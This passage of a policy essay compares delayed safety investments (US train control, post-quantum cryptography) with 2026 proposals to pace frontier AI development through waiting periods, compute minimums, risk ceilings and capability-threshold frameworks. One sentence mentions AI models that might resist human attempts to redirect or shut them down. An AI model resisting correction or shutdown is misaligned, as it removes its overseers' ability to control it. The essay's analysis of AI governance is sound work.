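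On 12 September 2008 a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, while its driver was sending text messages. It hit a freight train, killing 25 people and injuring more than 100. The next month Congress passed a law that required railroads to install train control by the end of 2015 on lines carrying passengers or the most dangerous chemicals.

Seven years was not enough time for railways to develop equipment that worked on one another's trains and to obtain radio frequencies and permits for thousands of masts. Two months before the deadline, after railways warned that they would stop running trains on the affected lines, Congress postponed it to the end of 2018. Railways that met certain conditions could then have up to two more years, according to the US Department of Transportation. The EU later postponed its AI rules for much the same reason.

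In December 2017, during the extension, an Amtrak passenger train derailed in Washington state, killing three passengers and injuring 57 people. The NTSB said the system could have prevented the derailment. The railways finished on 29 December 2020, when the system covered all 57,536 required miles and 41 railways, according to AASHTO Journal's *PTC Technology in Place on Mandated Rail Lines*. That was twelve years after the law and fifty after the first recommendation.

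The official cost figures complicate the view that companies simply put money before lives. In its 2010 rule, the Federal Railroad Administration estimated that train control would cost between $9.5 billion and $13.2 billion over 20 years, depending on the discount rate, and bring safety benefits of $440 million to $674 million. The costs were about 20 times the benefits. A rough check gives a similar ratio. If 300 people died in 50 years, the system would save about 120 lives in 20 years, at around $100 million each. The Department of Transportation at that time valued preventing a death at about $6 million. Counting injuries and damaged trains would narrow the gap but not close it.

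Past accidents are also an imperfect guide to future ones. A collision that released chlorine in a city centre could kill more people than all the crashes on the NTSB's list, and an average of past years gives that possibility little weight. Even so, on the government's own figures, the same money would have saved many more lives elsewhere, for example at road crossings. People died at Chatsworth because of the delay, but that alone doesn't prove that the railways should have installed the system sooner.

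The railways were still poor judges of whether to wait, because passengers and crews bore much of the loss. Federal law capped total compensation for the victims of one passenger accident at $200 million. The judge who divided that sum among the Chatsworth victims said it was not enough to cover their losses. A railway that expects to pay for only part of the damage will wait too long whenever the true costs and benefits are close.

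### Replacing the internet's locks

Computers use public-key cryptography to agree on secret keys and to check digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a piece of software. Its security depends on mathematical problems, such as factoring very large numbers, that ordinary computers cannot solve in a practical amount of time. A large enough quantum computer could solve the ones in common use, so in 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a public competition for replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. NIST published its first three standards in 2024.

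Testing such schemes takes years, and some fail late. SIKE remained a candidate until 2022, when researchers broke it in about an hour on an ordinary computer. HAWK, a newer candidate for signatures, had withstood two years of expert review when Anthropic used its Claude Mythos Preview model to look for weaknesses in it. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in that kind of cryptography.

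The attack cut the work needed to break the smallest version of HAWK from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a 67-million-fold reduction. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but restoring their intended strength would have required doubling the key size, and small size was HAWK's main attraction. Its designers withdrew it on 29 July 2026, the day after Anthropic published the attack, according to The Hacker News (2026). A separate paper, *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026), describes an even stronger attack that depends on four unproven assumptions about numbers.

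HAWK's failure hurt nobody because nobody had deployed it. People had also lost little by waiting for it, since ML-DSA, one of the 2024 standards, already did the same job with larger signatures. Mattsson had warned in a February 2026 post, *High‑level comments on additional signature schemes*, that HAWK was less mature than its rivals. He also expected NIST to finish its additional signature standards only around 2030, which he thought was too late for long-lived devices.

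### Why encryption cannot wait as long as signatures

An eavesdropper can copy encrypted messages today and keep them until a machine exists that can read them. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has warned that adversaries are already collecting such messages (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). The mathematician Michele Mosca's rule is that some data will be exposed if the time it must stay secret plus the time needed to switch to quantum-resistant encryption is longer than the time until the code-breaking machine arrives.

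Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for ten years, the switch takes four years, and the machine arrives in twelve. A record sent in year three will still need protection in year thirteen, so anything an eavesdropper copies between year two and the end of the switch is at risk. A hospital that finished switching in two years would avoid the problem. If the machine arrives in six years instead, records sent up to four years ago are already at risk, and switching now cannot protect copies already made.

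An organisation can wait longer for a good signature scheme than for good encryption. An attacker needs a quantum computer before they can forge a signature, and a signature that someone checked and relied on last year does no harm when the scheme later fails. The exception is equipment that cannot be updated, such as a satellite or power station controller that will run for 20 years with its signature check fixed in hardware. Its buyer has to choose the right scheme when buying it.

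Companies have switched early without relying entirely on an untested scheme. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tried out SIKE on real internet traffic, but always together with an established method, so that an attacker would have to break both. When SIKE failed three years later, the messages were still as safe against ordinary computers as they would have been without it. Google's Chrome browser later adopted a draft of ML-KEM, the 2024 standard for agreeing on keys, and switched to the final version by software update within months of its publication. Combining two methods uses more data and computing power, but it lets a company start before anyone knows which scheme will last.

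### The deadlines move forward

This approach faced a test in November 2026, when Anthropic told cryptographers about a new attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) judged it no practical threat. Even against the smallest versions of the two standards, the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on a quantum computer. Older attacks need vastly less computation, but they are also far beyond practical reach. The new attack does show that the standards' security grows more slowly with size than experts had believed, and the group expects the attack to improve.

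The group recommended that organisations go ahead rather than wait for something better, because a far smaller quantum computer would break the old systems. It also recommended hybrids built on different kinds of mathematics, and designs that let engineers quickly replace one scheme with another. This replaceability, known as crypto-agility, gives a system high upgrade capture. To achieve it, an organisation first has to find out where it uses cryptography, and that inventory will be useful whichever scheme it ends up adopting.

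On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography already in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", in the NSA's words, but wanted a faster move to the new quantum-resistant standards. An executive order had already moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030 (Otto 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). On 3 December NIST (2026) said it still had confidence in its standards. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they would finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. The weaknesses they found do not affect the new standards.

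Organisations that put off the work now have less time for it. In 2024 the White House estimated that the switch would cost federal civilian agencies about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, and doing it in half that time will probably cost more. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, calls panic an expensive way to carry out a major upgrade. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose statement Otto quotes, wants organisations with sensitive data to speed up but still advises most users to take a measured approach. A measured approach is sensible because a rushed replacement can introduce ordinary programming errors that attackers can exploit at once, without a quantum computer.

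AI has strengthened the arguments both for and against waiting. A candidate that survives a month of attacks by strong models has passed a harder test than it would have faced in 2020, so organisations can now learn more from a short wait. But the same models may find flaws in the old systems, and organisations can no longer assume that the danger is ten years away.

### What separates the cases

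The downside of waiting depended on what people had in the meantime, whether harm built up, and who suffered it. The table splits the cryptography case into encryption and signatures because they differ in whether harm built up.

| What was delayed | Substitute in the meantime | Harm from delay | Who bore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephones in Africa | Very little | Steady: lost trade, late medical help | Households and small firms |
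| American high-definition television | Ordinary colour television | Almost none | Viewers |
| A wider trial of reactor designs, had it happened | Coal, oil and hydroelectric plants | Steady, from coal smoke | The public and electricity customers |
| Train control | Signals, crews and some older automatic brakes | Steady, with occasional disasters | Passengers and crews |
| New encryption | Old encryption, which eavesdroppers may later break | Grows with every message copied | The people whom the data describes |
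| Extra signature schemes such as HAWK | ML-DSA | Little, except in long-lived equipment | Mostly equipment owners |

Television and the extra signature schemes are the clearest cases for waiting, because a working substitute existed and little harm built up. Encryption is the clearest case for starting early. A hospital that delays saves money, but its patients lose their privacy, perhaps many years later and without ever learning why.

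These conditions cover only the harm that waiting does. Skipping landlines in Africa did badly on all three, but it was still a good decision because a much cheaper technology arrived within a few years and reached far more people. Delaying train control also did badly, but the benefits of train control may still have been too small to justify its cost. So an organisation needs to know what it will gain by waiting as well as how waiting will affect others. For the railways, equipment became cheaper and better over fifty years. But they spent the last five of those years, after the original deadline, mostly finishing work that should have started earlier.

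People who bear the losses from their own decisions have a reason to choose well, but they can still be slow to admit a mistake. NHK and the Japanese electronics companies carried much of the cost of analogue television, yet they continued with it for years after a better system was in sight. They had engineers, reputations and a national project to defend.

Congress acted on train control only after 25 people had died at Chatsworth, although the NTSB had been describing the danger for decades. By contrast, governments and companies sped up the move to new encryption before anyone had reported an attack using the weaknesses in the old encryption, because laboratories had searched for those weaknesses and found them. A deliberate search can reveal a danger before it causes harm, but somebody has to pay for the search and be willing to publish an unwelcome result.

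### Why famous cases mislead

These cases are all well known because something striking happened. Hardly anybody writes about a railway that postponed a safety system for thirty years without an accident, or an early standard that worked without trouble until it was replaced.

Selective reporting can badly distort the lessons of past delays. Suppose that organisations delay 100 safety systems, and ten of the delays lead to a notorious disaster. If writers describe all ten disasters but only three of the 90 uneventful delays, delay will seem to end in disaster 77 per cent of the time (ten of 13 cases), when the true figure is 10 per cent. Stories about leapfrogging are biased in the other direction, because people remember the countries that skipped landlines for mobile phones and forget those that waited for a technology that never came.

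A better method is to start with a complete list drawn up before the outcomes were known, such as the 69 candidates that NIST's competition accepted in 2017. NIST has since chosen five for standards, so a company that had picked a candidate at random at the start would have had about a 7 per cent chance of picking a future standard. Many of the rest were sound and lost to faster or smaller rivals, but attackers broke a good number. This record is much stronger evidence for waiting for tested standards than HAWK's failure alone.

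Researchers could do the same for safety systems by tracing every recommendation that the NTSB issued in, say, 1970 to the present. They would need to record what it would have cost to act at once, how much cheaper it later became, and how many people were hurt in the meantime. The list would include recommendations that railways and airlines ignored without any further accident, cases that the history of train control leaves out.

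## Which rules could correct the timing of safety investment?

Safety work can come too late because each laboratory leaves shared research to the others, because developers don't allow for the lead time, or because they fear that stopping to do it would mean losing to a rival. A rule that corrects one of these failures may do nothing about the others. Slowing a race, for example, does not make anybody pay for shared research. Most proposals made in 2026 are aimed at the race.

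### What the proposals of 2026 would require

In July more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". As the AI Futures Project quotes it, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a slowdown itself, but the tools would give governments the means to slow development before anyone had to decide whether to do so.

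*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes three steps. Each developer would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, much as some banks have government supervisors working inside them. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and speed limits, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment now could greatly reduce the risk.

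In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about the essay, describes what they would require of companies at or near the frontier:

- They would assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government or licensed testers could block training runs as well as releases.
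- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A significantly more capable model could not help to improve its successors during a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days.
- Companies could not train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and that the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that waiting 14 days in each of six model generations would gain only 84 days, assuming research stops during each wait. Gould and Bostock, who do not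 make that assumption, give a lower estimate of 37 days.

The AI Futures Project's four options would slow development much more. The project suggests starting with the simplest and moving towards those that need more preparation, but using only one of the middle two.

| Option | Example | What auditors would check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power serves outside customers | That no chips train or improve models | Companies can stockpile training data for later |
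| Minimum compute shares | 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | How companies use their chips, and whether they publish | Most of the extra time comes at low capability levels |
| Lag on models used for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help | Which models do AI research | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Monthly risk ceiling | At most 1% existential risk per company per month | The risk itself, as outside assessors estimate it | Companies or the government can put pressure on the assessors |

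The 25 per cent minimum avoids much of the argument over what counts as safety research, because companies would have to publish nearly everything they did with that computing power. A company that used it for capability research would pay the full cost and share the results with its rivals. But companies might keep their newest code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the experiments less useful. The AI Futures Project would therefore start at about 5 per cent and raise the minimum once the arrangement was working.

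The 1 per cent ceiling is looser than it sounds. Three companies operating at the limit for 18 months would together create about a 42 per cent chance of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project itself calls the figure enormously high, and notes that American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure only once in a billion flight hours.

The AI Futures Project also thinks the US government could impose pacing with almost no preparation. A reader commenting on its post doubted this, because no existing statute mentions limits on training or the use of computing power, and the Supreme Court has recently read the president's emergency economic powers narrowly. If the reader is right, Congress would have to pass a law first, which would add to the lead time of every option.

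### Would pacing protect today's leaders?

VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture. Regulatory capture is when companies bend regulation to serve their own interests. A column in The Alpena News, *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated U.S. airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier. In The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), the same columnist tells the laboratories to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel".

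Whether pacing protects the leaders depends on the rule. Amodei's waiting period applies to models that advance the frontier, so it would slow the leader more than a company trying to catch up. Compute minimums are more likely to protect the leaders. A rule that companies use 70 per cent of their chips to serve customers would force a new laboratory with few customers to leave many chips idle. The AI Futures Project would apply the minimum only to frontier companies, but a challenger would become subject to it just as it was about to compete with them. A lower customer minimum for companies with little revenue would reduce this problem.

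The comparison with a cartel also fits some rules better than others. Cartels usually raise prices by selling less, whereas a 70 per cent minimum would make companies sell more of their existing products. But the minimum would also delay better products, and companies under less pressure to improve might spend less on development.

Sacks had made a different objection in September, replying to Amodei, "go ahead, you guys are the frontier" (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). Any laboratory is free to slow down alone, but one that fears preemption wants its rivals to slow down too, and an agreement between competitors to limit their speed may break antitrust law. Amodei asks for government help for this reason. Häggström, however, argues that a company on course to destroy the world should delay doing so whatever its rivals do.

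Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the head of the company winning the race should not decide how fast it goes. This objection holds whether or not Amodei is sincere. It supports giving the decision to a public agency with its own evaluators, but it is a poor reason to have no limit at all.

### Can a government limit both risk and delay?

Supporters of pacing want to keep risk low without letting a rival country take the lead. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines whether a government can promise both before it knows how productive safety research is. Gan caps the risk from each of three companies at about 1.6 per cent a month. He also allows no capability level to arrive more than 12 months late, because the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped.

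At the end of Gan's 18-month scenario, the most advanced model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling if nobody had done any safety research. Researchers would have to halve the hazard almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even with all the developer's computing power, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The deadline is 30 months, the original 18 plus 12. If research is only 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, the work takes at least 30 months. Below that productivity, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

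The true minimum is higher, because a developer that uses every chip for safety research has none left for development. Gan therefore tests a policy in which the developer devotes all its computing power to safety research for 12 months. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then follow its original development path exactly one year late, using an eighth of its chips instead of half. The rest go to more safety research. Under this policy, the developer keeps both promises as long as productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed level. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent. The chance at full speed is 75 per cent, though that figure uses the assumed productivity.

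Customers would get no service for 30 months, but they would lose only 13 per cent of the value of five years' service, because computing power grows so fast that most of that value comes later. A company that depends on sales could hardly survive such a gap without public money. If research is as productive as Gan assumes, a version with 7.5 months of learning would lose 4.1 per cent of the value. Better evidence about research productivity would therefore be very valuable, but nobody has yet measured it.

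These results, like Gan's on pauses, come from an invented scenario, so the relationships between the numbers are more useful than their exact values. By the same arithmetic, doubling the risk ceiling lowers the minimum productivity from 0.57 to 0.47, and allowing 24 months of delay lowers it to 0.41. An agreement with China could make the longer delay possible, since the deadline exists only because a rival might overtake.

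Without such an agreement, a legislature has to decide whether to give up its promise on timing or its promise on risk if research goes badly. Fixed compute shares settle how long development will take but leave the risk uncertain. A risk ceiling limits the risk, but development could be delayed for years. If the legislature promises both without saying which takes priority, whoever is in office when they conflict will have to choose, probably under strong pressure not to fall behind.

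### Whose computing power should pay for safety?

A developer can free computing power for more safety research by serving customers less or by doing less capability research. In Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the developer starts with 45 per cent of its computing power serving customers, 50 per cent in capability research and 5 per cent in safety research. The rule that lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent takes the extra power from customers, mostly early on, when they lose less because the models are weaker and when the knowledge gained protects against more of the hazard ahead. Customers give up about two months' worth of service. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25 per cent, the same rule would lower it to 14 per cent.

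Taking computing power for safety research from capability research also hurts customers, because it delays the end of development. They wait longer for better models and for the chips that will be freed when capability research ends. Gan finds that taking the power from capability research does less harm than taking it from customers if customers will receive less than 63.5 per cent of computing power after development ends. If every freed chip can serve them, they will receive 95 per cent, so the power for safety research should come from customers. If none can, perhaps because the data centres suit only training, their share will stay at 45 per cent, and capability research should give up some power as well.

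The answer also changes if capability research already uses most of the computing power, because a cut then causes less delay. If its share is above about 64 per cent, capability research is the cheaper source even if customers could use every freed chip. Anthropic may be above that threshold. At least 73 per cent of its computing costs did not go towards serving paying customers, but that figure also includes safety research and free users.

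At this budget, the timing of the extra safety work matters more than the source of its resources. Doing the work early instead of spreading it evenly accounts for seven percentage points of the reduction, while also allowing cuts to capability research adds less than one. A legislature that cannot agree on the source could therefore start with customers' share and still get most of the benefit, if it starts soon.

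### Promises that wait for a threshold

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published frameworks that promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of capability. Keeping this promise costs little while the threshold is far away, because the developer does not have to pay for protection against dangers its models cannot yet pose. It can build the safeguards later, with better tools.

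A promise to build safeguards once a model crosses a capability threshold works only if the developer can detect the crossing and finish the safeguards before models reach a dangerous level. Suppose capability doubles every six months and the threshold is a quarter of the dangerous level, so models reach that level 12 months after crossing the threshold. If testing takes three months and building takes nine, the safeguards are ready just in time. If capability then starts doubling every three months, models reach the dangerous level after six months and the safeguards are six months late. To have them ready in time, the developer would have to lower the threshold to a sixteenth of the dangerous level. A threshold chosen during slow progress can therefore be too high once progress speeds up.

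Developers can tighten safeguards when a model may have passed a danger threshold, instead of waiting for proof. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had passed the threshold for help with dangerous weapons. Anthropic could do this on the day of release only because it had already built the safeguards.

A government threshold can also fail if its testers are slow. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines an American proposal that would require a federal testing centre to evaluate models before release. The centre could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline, so the requirement would be weak if the centre were understaffed. Making releases wait for the result would protect the public better, but an underfunded centre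 could then delay safe products for months.

The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing would be right once AI can fully automate software engineering. But it warns against just waiting until then, because the government might change its mind, or people might not agree that AI had reached that milestone until it had already passed more dangerous ones. It wants the government and companies to try all four options now, starting with a safety minimum of 5 to 20 per cent.

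### How developers have changed their promises

Developers' frameworks now cover more dangers, but their promises to stop have become weaker or more conditional. In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended its framework to models that might resist human attempts to redirect them or shut them down, and to large internal deployments. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

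Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026. Time reported that under the new policy, Anthropic promises a delay only if its leaders believe both that the company is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The steps Anthropic took in November are no firmer, since Amodei calls them experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Parekh.

A promise that depends on what rivals do is reasonable if a developer that stops alone achieves little. But if every framework allows its owner to relax when another developer does, one careless company can weaken them all. Developers are also most tempted to revise their frameworks when they reach the threshold, because a pause that was easy to promise two years earlier now means giving up a finished model while competitors sell theirs.

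Thresholds may still influence what companies do. OpenAI probably paused training in August 2026 partly because of doubt about whether Astra had crossed one, though the Hugging Face break-in had also given the company reason to act.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and, within 30 days, any important change and the reasons for it, but it does not stop them from weakening a promise. A law could require a year's notice before a weaker version took effect, which would prevent a developer from loosening its threshold in the week a model crossed it. A deposit like the one Tan proposes for deployment would make breaking the promise expensive. Amodei's fifth principle would put the thresholds in law, so developers would no longer set them.

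### Matching the rule to the failure

Joint funding, advance purchase commitments and disclosure could begin without a general limit on development. The table compares these three measures with two of the proposals above.

| Rule | Does it reduce free riding? | Does it allow for lead time? | Does it weaken preemption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint funding | Yes, if the project needs every contributor | Only if the money comes early | No |
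| Advance purchase commitment | Partly, among the buyers who sign | Yes | No |
| Disclosure of internal capabilities | No | A little, by giving earlier warning | Yes, if rivals can respond |
| Minimum share for published safety research | Yes | Partly | Partly, because every company has less left for capability research |
| Waiting period before a model helps build the next | No | Slightly | Yes, among the companies it covers |

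Joint funding works best when each party contributes only if all the others do. The five laboratories would each gain $6 million from a tool that costs $5 million today. If each pays $1 million, each comes out $5 million ahead. Without a deal, they wait 3.2 years until the tool is cheap enough for one of them to buy alone, and even a laboratory that then gets it free gains only about $4.3 million in today's money. Each laboratory therefore does better by joining, as long as one refusal cancels the project. If the other four would go ahead anyway, the fifth can keep its $1 million and still gain the full $6 million, so each laboratory again has a reason to free ride.

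Joint research also avoids most of the argument about cartels, because the laboratories would not be agreeing to limit what they sell. Since 1984, American law has treated joint research more leniently than other agreements between competitors. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up an AI Safety Fund with several donors, but it began with little more than $10 million. The AI Futures Project's minimum for published research would make such contributions compulsory and far larger.

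An advance purchase commitment is a binding promise to buy something that does not exist yet, provided that it meets an agreed standard. Suppose a secure testing centre costs $20 million and takes two years to build, and five laboratories would each pay $5 million for access if they needed it. A builder who sees a 60 per cent chance of that need expects $15 million in revenue, which is less than the construction cost, and does not start. Once the need is certain, the centre still takes two years to build. If the laboratories commit now, the builder can count on $25 million for a centre that meets the standard, and starts at once. The laboratories give up some option value, because they have to pay even if the danger never appears.

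In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion in advance to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Drug companies had already developed suitable vaccines or were close to it, so the case is better evidence about building capacity early than about inventing something new. In AI, advance commitments suit secure buildings, testing staff and chips with verification features, because a buyer can describe what is needed. Grants are better for alignment research that nobody can yet specify. Even for testing, the contract should require good results on the models in use at delivery, or the builder may deliver a test that works well only on older models.

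Neither kind of funding helps a developer afraid to slow down because a rival may be racing in secret. Embedded evaluators could help, as Fudenberg and Koh suggested, but disclosure can also make a race worse. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) modelled teams that can gain speed by taking fewer precautions, and found that the danger can increase when teams know more about one another's capabilities. A team that learns it is just behind has a reason to skip precautions. Evaluators should therefore tell rivals whether each company is keeping to an agreed limit, and give details of its capabilities only to a government agency. Without a limit to report on, companies may use even a careful disclosure scheme mainly to judge how hard they have to race.
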